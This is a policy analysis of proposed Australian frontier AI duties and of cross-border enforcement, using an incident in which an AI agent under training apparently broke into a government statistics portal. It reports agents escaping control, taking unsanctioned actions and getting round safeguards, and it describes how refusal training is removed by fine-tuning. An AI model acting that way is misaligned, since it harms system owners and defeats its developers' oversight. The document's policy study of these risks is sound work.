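A company can hold every standard certificate for office computer security without anyone checking whether an AI agent could escape, or how soon staff would notice. A regulator could test this directly by arranging for an agent to contact a forbidden address during an ordinary run, without warning the staff on duty, and timing their response.

### Independent evaluation

The announced duty to "allow" independent evaluation does not specify who does it, when, or what happens after a bad result. Officials said the AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute's original funding is about A$7.5 million a year for all its work, and the committee wants it to have more. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body that publishes Information Age, asked how the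 public would know the testers were capable of the job.

The committee's more ambitious scheme would place evaluators inside the company, with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Anthropic and OpenAI have already pledged something similar. For developers that train their models abroad, the committee suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could do the work, according to Piper Alderman. Companies would then not have to host a separate team from every country, but Australia would depend on evaluators it did not appoint.

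This duty has the best evidence behind it of those discussed here. Britain's institute found ways around GPT-5's refusals, recorded agents taking unsanctioned actions, and showed that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network. Its work covers cyber attack better than the other two risks. It also depends on developers' cooperation, so the results are weaker evidence of what skilled testers could find at a reluctant company.

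Evaluation is a formality if testers get only a few days with a model whose filters are still on, or if poor results have no consequences. A statute could guarantee testers enough time and access, and name the authority that can delay a release based on their findings. The Australian announcement does not yet include either provision.

### Incident reporting and the Medicare dates

A reporting duty helps most with loss of control and cyber attack, because a quick warning lets the victim close a flaw and lets other developers check their own agents. It helps less with biological weapons, because an attempt may look like ordinary research until very late. As the Medicare case shows, the duty needs to define a reportable incident, set a deadline, and specify the event from which the deadline runs.

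Information Age reports that the agent gained access on 19 June 2026, that OpenAI had recorded this internally by 12 August, and that the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September (all dates in Australian time). OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the access and at least another 29 to report it.

The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the table treats it as if it had already been in force.

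| Rule | Deadline | Due date counted from the access | Due date counted from discovery | Email late by (from discovery) | Does the definition cover the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 5 days | 24 June | 17 August | 24 days | Arguable |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 July | 27 August | 14 days | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 22 June | 15 August | 26 days | No |

All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. The dates counted from the access show when reports would have been due under a stricter rule, and OpenAI would have missed all of them before it knew about the incident. Even when counted from discovery, the longest deadline had passed at least two weeks before the email was sent.

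The definitions let OpenAI off, however. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

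Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The agent got past Services Australia's controls, but no published account describes it as deceiving OpenAI. New York's amended law closely follows California's, so the result there is the same.

The EU case is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agent's actions led to none of these. However, the Code includes cyber attacks among cybersecurity breaches, and running commands on a government server without permission is a cyber attack in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't serious, since the Australian government called it "low impact", and that the Act doesn't cover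 an unreleased model acting in Australia. If those arguments failed, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. None of the three laws would have required it to tell Services Australia.

OpenAI's newer promise is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. News reports that reached a minister's office in September said the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counting from 12 August, those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August. Publishing an incident is also different from warning the victim, who may need to repair a flaw before anyone else hears about it.

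### What a better reporting rule would cover

The Rapid Review's wording is much closer to what happened. Its third recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and either phrase fits an agent that breaks into a government portal. A definition based on unauthorised access to someone else's system would be even clearer.

A good definition with a short deadline would still have fixed only part of the delay. If d is the time a developer takes to notice an incident, r the time it takes to report it and h the time before the report reaches the officials who can assess it, the total delay is

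T = d + r + h.

In the Medicare case T was 92 days, made up of 54 days for d, 29 for r and nine for the email to reach the AI Safety Institute. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have cut r to three days and T to 66. Only better monitoring can shorten d, the largest part, so a reporting duty should be paired with a security duty. A deadline counted from the event itself would push developers to monitor more closely, but it would also put an honest company in breach when nobody could have noticed the intrusion in time.

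The government could reduce h by itself, at little cost, by setting up a single reporting point with someone always on duty. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, even though the agency's cyber operations centre worked around the clock.

Three days may also be too long for the victim. According to HeadTopics, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is roughly right, the developer should warn the system's owner immediately and send the regulator a fuller account later.

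That account should contain enough for someone else to investigate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of useful information: logs of what the agent did, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools it used. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it still had records of old runs to search. A developer that deleted its logs every month would not have had those records in August.

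Developers run agents on such a scale that a duty to report every departure from instructions would produce more reports than the regulator could review, and it could miss another incident like the Medicare case. The law could instead require developers to notify the regulator promptly when an agent reaches an outside system, and to submit regular summaries of the attempts they contained. The summaries would still be useful because a rise in contained attempts can warn of a growing risk.

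### Protecting companies that report

A company that reports its own mistake gives the regulator evidence that could be used against the company. Australia has dealt with this problem for victims of cyber attacks through "limited use" protections. If a company volunteers information to the cyber agencies, regulators generally cannot use it to penalise the company. The Rapid Review recommended exploring similar protections for reports of AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

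In its October letter, the committee proposed such protection for information that frontier companies disclose voluntarily. Its final report goes further and would protect information that the law requires them to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found. Piper Alderman points out that the ministers' announcement on the six duties did not mention such protection.

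The case for protection is strong because developers see most incidents first, and often nobody else sees them. An employee who finds an embarrassing log entry should know that reporting it will help the company. But if the company's own report is the only evidence, protection may amount to immunity. Services Australia could check its server's logs to see what the agent had done, but OpenAI held the records that would show whether it had taken reasonable care. To investigate independently, a regulator would need the power to demand those records.

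Companies could be protected from penalties only if they report promptly and completely, and the protection could exclude penalties for reporting late or hiding something. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have lost the protection because it took 29 days to report. Such a rule would give companies that report quickly an advantage over those that wait to see whether anyone notices.

### A published framework

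Frontier companies would also have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, as most leading developers already do. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the Australian bill keeps the announcement's wording, a company could comply without following its own framework.

Publishing frameworks has some value for all three risks. Employees, journalists and regulators can compare what a company does with what it said it would do, and they can easily spot a framework that leaves out biological weapons or internal use. However, Zhu found that most changes developers make to existing commitments weaken them, often without a clear announcement.

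Of the six Australian duties, this duty starts out closest to paperwork, so its details need the most care. California lets a company explain a material change up to 30 days after making it. Australia could instead require a company to give notice before it weakens a commitment, and to mark the change in the text. The regulator would then have time to object, and the company would find it harder to relax a threshold just as its newest model approached it.

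### Licences for training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an authority's approval before it trains or releases a model. A licence to train would have to be based on the developer's security, its monitoring plans and the abilities of its previous model, because the new model can't be tested before it exists. A licence to release could be based on test results.

Australia's plan contains neither. The committee's recommendation 25 proposes a licence for large data centres and similar facilities, rather than for models, with standards for power, water and location. Another recommendation comes slightly closer to licensing models, as it would let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them.

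The British business committee proposed stronger powers, which would let a regulator pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. If the regulator does nothing, a developer can carry on under these powers but would have to wait under a licensing system. Licensing therefore protects the public better when the regulator is slow or understaffed, but the delays make it more expensive for developers.

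The argument for licensing is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and a virus designed with that model's help would be even harder to contain. Requiring a licence to train also has an advantage for loss of control, because the requirement applies before there is a model that could escape.

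Licensing also raises practical problems. Developers update their models constantly, and the change from one version of Claude Mythos Preview to the next doubled its success rate in a simulated attack. Requiring a new licence for every version would create a permanent backlog, but licensing only the first would miss changes of that size. Delays also hurt hospitals and banks that want to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. A regulator without enough expertise will tend to approve any model that comes with thick documentation, and the developer can then cite the approval if something goes wrong.

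A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators a stop power over most models and require a licence only for irreversible releases. That would not have prevented the Medicare incident, which involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released. A licence to train might have prevented it, if the licence had barred agents from reaching the open internet unsupervised during training or testing.

### A failure-to-prevent offence

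A prosecutor who charges a developer with unauthorised access has to prove intent and knowledge. The Rapid Review's eighth recommendation suggests an offence that would not require proof of either. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company failed "to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Australia's foreign bribery law is a precedent. Since 2024, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to stop it. The burden of proof is on the company because it holds the relevant evidence. The same reasoning applies well to AI developers, which hold the logs, test results and internal warnings.

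The offence would also remove the advantage that current law gives developers with poor monitoring, because poor monitoring would become part of the case against them. Burke seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

It's less clear how the offence would apply to the Medicare case. OpenAI was responsible for the model, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a low-impact intrusion was "harmful conduct". According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws. The offence would be even harder to apply to biological weapons. When a person uses a model's advice to make a weapon, most people would say that the person engaged in the harmful conduct, so the offence would have to mention assistance to cover this.

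A requirement to take "reasonable steps" would also add paperwork, as companies may buy training courses and policy manuals mainly to show a jury. If courts judge reasonableness by what other developers do, a careless practice could look reasonable because it is common in the industry. Official standards on monitoring and containment would give courts a better basis for judgment.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who wants OpenAI prosecuted, thinks the people in charge should be criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". It is still undecided whether penalties will apply to directors. Personal liability would get managers' attention, though it might make them less willing to put their concerns in writing.

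Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the review also offered the option of a criminal penalty for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", such as knowingly hiding an incident from the regulator or lying about a test. This may be the more useful of the two options, because an offence that depends on harm comes too late for a risk such as an engineered virus. With this penalty, a prosecutor could bring a case before anybody was hurt, and would have to prove only what the company knew and failed to do.

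### Broad duties and detailed standards

The six duties are broad, and the last, to respond to updated standards as technologies change, suggests that the details will come later. This makes sense, because a statute that named the British institute's hardest simulated network as its test would have been out of date almost as soon as parliament passed it.

If the Australian act refers only to "serious risks", a company could claim to comply without testing for biological weapons, cyber attack or loss of control, as it could in South Korea. A vague duty also makes it hard for a regulator to prove a breach and for a company to know when it has done enough.

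The best choice probably depends on the duty. A deadline needs an exact figure to work, and parliament could write that into the act, along with the three risks and the regulator's powers. The regulator could then set the tests and change them within weeks. Standards that officials write get less scrutiny than laws, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies concerned. The permanent parliamentary inquiry that the committee proposed would provide some of that scrutiny by monitoring AI and quickly reviewing new regulation.

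Frontier AI needs a careful definition. The government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", so the threshold rises as the best models improve. Britain's cyber security agency expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, and by then Astra's level may no longer be the cutting edge. The developer of such a model could then have no duties, even though its model would be as good at breaking into a hospital's computer systems as Astra was when it led the field. Adding a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities to the relative test would close that gap.

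### Harms below the frontier

A frontier-only law would not help a job applicant rejected by a badly designed hiring program, or a girl whose classmates use a cheap app to put her face into a pornographic image. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had such people in mind in its 2024 paper, which opens with a content warning about deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. Many more Australians will suffer harms like these than will be exposed to an engineered virus, so critics could fairly object that the government dropped guardrails for common harms and later returned with some for rare harms.

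The two kinds of rule serve different purposes, though, and a country can have both. A hiring program needs checks on its data and a way for applicants to complain, and the employer can best provide them. The Productivity Commission's concern about cost applies mainly to rules for such uses. The six duties would affect only a handful of companies, so parliament could pass them without first deciding how to regulate everyone else.

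Some rules for ordinary AI are coming. Australian organisations face new transparency requirements for automated decisions from 10 December 2026. The committee's final report also makes recommendations on labelling AI-generated content, monitoring at work, and chatbots that give legal or financial advice or mental health support. According to Piper Alderman, the ministers said the AI Standards legislation would also cover "other policy areas", but they made no commitments on these. For now, a rejected applicant must rely mainly on discrimination and privacy law.

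## Enforcing rules on foreign developers and open-weight models

A guardrail has to bind the company that trained the model, which for most governments is a foreign company. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. According to published estimates, no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had both used less compute than that.

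A country can tax a foreign company's sales on its territory and set conditions for them, so Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that these governments face companies they "cannot license or tax". However, a country cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in California or order staff in Hangzhou to stop a training run. Its influence depends on what the developer wants from it, such as customers or a site for a data centre.

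### Market access and fines

Governments usually enforce rules on foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in their markets. A developer that wants to sell a model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, wherever it trained the model. The law firm BCLP explains that a signatory to the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks before placing it on the market. Providers from outside the EU generally must also appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact. The Commission's enforcement powers include recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

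Fines are harder to collect. Courts in one country generally will not enforce another country's penalties, so a developer with no property in the country can refuse to pay. The government's last resort is to shut it out of the market. The most that the government can make the developer lose is therefore roughly

min(F, A + V),

where F is the fine, A is the value of the developer's assets in the country, and V is the profit it expects from future sales there.

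Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year worldwide, 2 per cent of it in one country. A fine of 3 per cent of local revenue would be €12 million, which the developer might treat as a cost of doing business. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be €600 million. That is more than the €400 million the developer earns in the country each year, so a company with few assets there might leave instead of paying. A country of five million people probably isn't a big enough market to make the larger fine a credible threat, though the EU is.

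Australia has a little more leverage. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, and a company is less likely to ignore the regulator of a country where it is building.

A government that depends on a foreign model will hesitate to threaten its developer. Shutting the developer out would deprive the country's own banks and hospitals of a tool that helps them find flaws in their systems. A foreign government can also cut off access. Mondaq's *The Evolution Of Regulatory Enforcement* mentions a US order that barred foreign nationals from certain Anthropic models. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, committee chair Chi Onwurah used similar restrictions to argue that Britain might lose access "at the whim of its partners".

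### Purchasing, shared tests and joint standards

Governments are also large customers. Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, though not legally enforceable, specifies what evidence a supplier must produce. A purchaser can ask for test results on the underlying model as well as on the product. Because the developer supplies the same model to many customers, those results also help the government judge the risk from the model's other users. If the results are bad, though, the purchaser can only refuse to buy.

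Governments can also use their purchasing to support industrial policy. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement to give AI companies in middle powers (advanced economies other than the United States and China) their first large customers. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in their sample that favoured domestic suppliers in this way.

Testing is expensive, and developers will not want to host a separate team from every country. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes, could let several countries rely on the same tests. An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested this for models trained offshore. Members with few specialists, such as Kenya, might gain the most. But most of the institutes cannot act on bad results, so each country would still need a regulator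 with that power.

Some countries could rely on the EU's enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research group that works on AI safety in the Global South. A country would record serious incidents under the same harm categories as the EU's Code and share the records with the AI Office, which can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. But the better-resourced partner would tend to set the agenda and methods, and the country supplying the evidence could not make the office act.

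Joint standards would let small markets demand more. If a change to the model costs the developer c, and its markets in n countries are worth V₁, V₂ and so on, it has a commercial reason to accept a common demand when

c < V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ.

Five markets each worth €100 million to a developer could together secure a change that costs it €300 million, which none could secure alone, if they all asked for the same change and refused separate deals. Even the EU and South Korea do not yet cover the same models. To fall within South Korea's class, a model must meet a computing power threshold ten times the EU's, use state-of-the-art technology and have a severe potential impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the EU's heavier duties but fall outside South Korea's class.

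The Commons business committee wants ministers to publish within three months their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The aims would include cooperation on access to models, incident reporting and high-risk releases, and an assessment of options for a treaty. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee insists that talks must not delay safeguards at home.

### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

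In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot constrain frontier developers and that they damage their own interests by trying. Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who supports much of the work on AI safety, addresses the essay to people in that field.

Leicht rejects the claim that rules on market entry leave development alone. If a developer can't feasibly build a separate product for an important market, a condition on entry changes how it develops the product for everyone. The United States will therefore, he argues, treat such a rule as interference with its own industry. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code is well designed, but expects enforcement to fail once it becomes burdensome, because a developer can ask the American government for help and European governments fear retaliation.

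Europe's data protection law influenced companies around the world. Leicht attributes this partly to low public attention, which let officials settle the details quietly and companies build their systems around the law before serious opposition formed. AI now gets the attention of presidents and voters, so he expects opposition much earlier. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American AI companies.

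Leicht is no more hopeful about treaties, since the United Nations has no real authority over an issue when a major power objects. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force an agreement. He calls their plan admirably honest about what an agreement would take, but thinks no government would adopt it because each participant would gain so much by defecting.

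Leicht wants middle powers to focus on how they use AI, on resilience against misuse, and on technology that helps defenders. In the longer term, he wants allied democracies to build frontier models themselves, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. A country with its own frontier developer would have more influence, but building one would take years and do nothing about the models already in use.

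### Replies to Leicht

Leicht wrote before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to the Commission and answered its questions, and it is assessing their answers. This is some evidence against his view, but answering questions takes little effort. He predicted trouble when a rule became burdensome, and the Commission has not yet publicly ordered a developer to change or withdraw a model. Formal proceedings this winter would test his prediction better.

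The developers' own views weaken Leicht's argument more. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry they would welcome a law requiring them to notify victims, and Amodei wants mandatory testing. A company has little reason to ask Washington for protection from a rule it supports. Leicht may still be right about a rule that blocked a release, particularly if the American government wanted the model.

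Schwab and colleagues point out that these countries have mostly taken Leicht's advice already, since the great majority of their provisions concern how organisations buy and use AI. Their laws still leave a developer free to decide whether its model will help with a weapon, and more rules on use would not close that gap. Leicht would rely on defensive measures instead, so his case depends on how well they work.

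Leicht also presents influencing AI development and preparing for its effects as a trade-off. This is true for a small campaign group, which has limited staff and can lose its credibility with one unpopular proposal, but a government can require incident reports and pay for better cyber defences in the same year. In a forum comment on Leicht's essay, Oladimeji adds that the advice to pursue the national interest assumes a country with working institutions and real technical capacity, like Canada or Britain.

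In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht concedes that investors might be less ambitious if much of the world slowed the spread of AI through regulation, although the great powers would keep their home markets. Middle powers therefore have some influence if enough of them act together. They can't force a developer to abandon a model its home government wants, but requiring developers to report break-ins would be a much smaller demand.

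### Paperwork and safeguards across borders

Whether one jurisdiction's rules protect people elsewhere depends on what the developer has to change. The policy writer J. Christoph, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that companies complied with European data protection law by rebuilding the systems that collect and store personal data. Running a second, weaker system elsewhere then made little economic sense. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which costs little compared with building the model.

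Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, and that the Code would become the worldwide baseline for its signatories because a separate model for each market would cost too much. Christoph agrees only for frontier models whose safeguards require changes to the model, and only if the EU specifies the requirements early enough.

The measures that BCLP lists as examples in the Code differ in how readily they spread to other countries. Removing dangerous material from the training data will usually spread, because the developer would have to repeat much of the training to produce a model trained on that material. Training a model to refuse certain requests happens later in development and costs less to vary between countries. A developer can stage access differently in each country by changing an account setting. Protection against theft spreads almost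 automatically, because a thief who copies the parameters can use them anywhere.

The first step of Leicht's argument supports Iradukunda. If developers can't feasibly make separate products for different markets, a European rule that changes the model also protects Australians and Kenyans, for as long as the EU can enforce it. Some governments already count on this. An expert who reviewed the findings for Schwab and colleagues said Switzerland has no rules of its own because it relies on the EU Act's reach. Switzerland saves the cost of a regulator but has no vote on the rules, including on whether the EU weakens them.

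### Harm from a model that nobody sold

Rules on market entry work least well when the model is not for sale. The agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal was a prototype still in training. OpenAI had not offered it to anyone in Australia, so a duty to test a model before selling it there would not have applied.

The EU Act has a similar difficulty. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act. OpenAI could say that an agent browsing live government websites during training falls outside this definition, even though the agent is acting in the real world. The Commission could answer that a provider with models already on the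 market has continuing duties to manage the risks of those models. That argument is easier to make if the escaped agent used a version of one of them.

Several other legal hooks do not depend on the sale of the model that caused the harm.

| Legal hook | Link to the country | Does it cover a model in training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before sale | Sale of that model | Generally not | Starts too late |
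| Duty on companies that operate in the country | Any business there | Yes, if the law covers development | Misses companies with no business there |
| Computer crime offence | The computer that the agent entered | Yes | Needs proof of intent and a defendant within reach |
| Negligence | Damage suffered there | Yes | Needs damage that a court will compensate |
| Law of the developer's home | The developer's location or market | Sometimes | The victim's government cannot enforce it |

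Australia's plan, as Piper Alderman describes it, uses the second of these links and covers every stage of development. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, so it could owe duties for a prototype that no Australian customer has seen. The bill should make this explicit, because a court may otherwise hesitate to apply an Australian statute to a training run in California. The plan would not cover a foreign laboratory with no Australian business.

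Criminal law covers that laboratory in principle. Australia's computer offences apply to conduct abroad when the result occurs in Australia, as it does when someone breaks into an Australian server. If all the conduct took place abroad and the defendant is foreign, the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution, so diplomacy is likely to affect the decision. Intent is still hard to prove. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm, which Mayger reports, would remove that obstacle, but parliament would have to apply it to conduct abroad in the same way. Extradition would also be doubtful, because it normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and it would not help against a company, which can only be fined.

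The developer's home government is better placed to act. California's SB 53 covers risks from internal use and applies to the companies whose agents caused most of the known incidents. It would help if governments agreed that a regulator that learns of an intrusion in another country must tell its counterpart there, much as health authorities warn each other about outbreaks.

### What happens to safeguards after an open release

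Even a developer willing to comply with the rules soon loses control of an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the parameters can pass copies on. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says these models come with "no undo button". The Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model and ask websites to delete it, but copies already downloaded would still work.

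Removing the safeguards is fairly simple. Filters and account monitoring are separate software on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the model's parameters, because the developer trained it to refuse. A user can reverse this by training the model further on examples in which it answers such requests, until it also answers similar ones. This takes far less computing power than building a model, since the parameters already contain the knowledge.

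Safeguards can also weaken by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that retrained an open-weight model on its own records could therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones, governments and companies have some time to prepare. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink, but the models it compared are now long out of date. More recently, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so the forecast implies a lag of roughly 4 to 16 months.

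That range matters a good deal when models improve quickly. If the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, a model that lags by L months can complete tasks that are

2^(−L/d)

times as long. With the UK AI Security Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months for d, a lag of four months leaves open-weight models with tasks about 55 per cent as long as those of the best closed models. A lag of 16 months leaves them with about 9 per cent.

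But attackers only need a model that is good enough for their target. Once a closed model can break into a typical hospital network, the lag is the time the hospital has before anyone can download a model that can do the same. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that an open model steadily four months behind the frontier would put defenders "on a clock", because terrorists and hostile states would soon have whatever the leading developers had built.

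Open-weight models can also lag much less in general ability than in a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against weapons misuse. By July, according to the Centre for Future Generations, an updated version of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so the two models may have differed in that ability. Without a common test for it, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's precautions had kept it from the public.

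### Openness and dependence on foreign suppliers

Open-weight models have benefits. Researchers can examine how they work, and a clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and saw a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Centre for Future Generations admits that there is little direct evidence of what open-weight models add to the economy, and relies partly on studies of open-source software.

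Open-weight models also protect a country without a frontier developer from losing access to AI models, because foreign governments and suppliers cannot switch off a model that is already running on local computers. The Australian committee recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can restrict access, even when the supplier is in a close ally, and recommended support for adapting open-weight models. A government in this position therefore has reason both to want capable open-weight models and to worry about how people will use them.

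A ban on all open releases would sacrifice these benefits, mostly to prevent harm that ordinary models cannot cause. European law already distinguishes between open models by risk. According to interface, a technology policy think tank, the Code's transparency chapter exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Small open models therefore avoid much of the paperwork required for the most capable ones.

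### Duties before release and defences afterwards

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published, so the developer's main duties have to apply before publication. The developer should try to remove the model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do, because testing with the safeguards in place shows little about what a determined user could do. Removing dangerous biology from the training data should protect for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because a user would have to add the missing knowledge back. Filtering the data works less well against cyber attack, where the skill comes largely from general programming ability.

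The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered release, in which a developer widens access to a model only as far as it can show is safe. The developer might first offer access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, then give approved researchers more access, and publish the parameters last. OpenAI's decision to delay an open-weight model in 2025 because of safety concerns shows that a company can work this way. However, OpenAI acted under its own framework, with no outside oversight.

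In a staged release, the developer must not share the model's parameters too early, because they can leak. In 2023 Meta sent the parameters of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted them online within about a week. Giving researchers access through the developer's servers is safer, but it prevents some of the research that makes openness valuable.

The best objection to these duties is that holding back one model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. A regulator could account for this by comparing each new model with those anyone can already download. A developer whose model added nothing dangerous could publish it after a quick check, while a model far more capable than existing open models would get a much closer review. This would also stop developers from justifying the release of a much more capable model by pointing to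 a weaker one.

Foreign releases remain the hardest to control. A Chinese developer that releases its model weights for free may have no sales or property in Britain or Australia, so a fine would do almost nothing to deter it. A government can forbid its own companies to use the model, but criminals will still download it. Only the developer's own government can require a safety test before release, which is a good reason to include open-weight models in talks with China.

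Defences outside the model, such as DNA screening and faster network repairs, work regardless of who built the model. Leicht favours them partly because they serve each country's own interest, so a government can fund them without foreign agreement. They take time and money to put in place. If a developer delays an open release by six months, a small hospital has six more months to repair its network.

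Loss of control is harder to defend against in this way. When an agent built on a closed model misbehaves, the developer can stop the model everywhere. With an open-weight agent, only whoever is running it or the cloud provider renting out the computers can stop it. Cloud providers would need to know whom to contact and have someone on duty who could shut the agent down.
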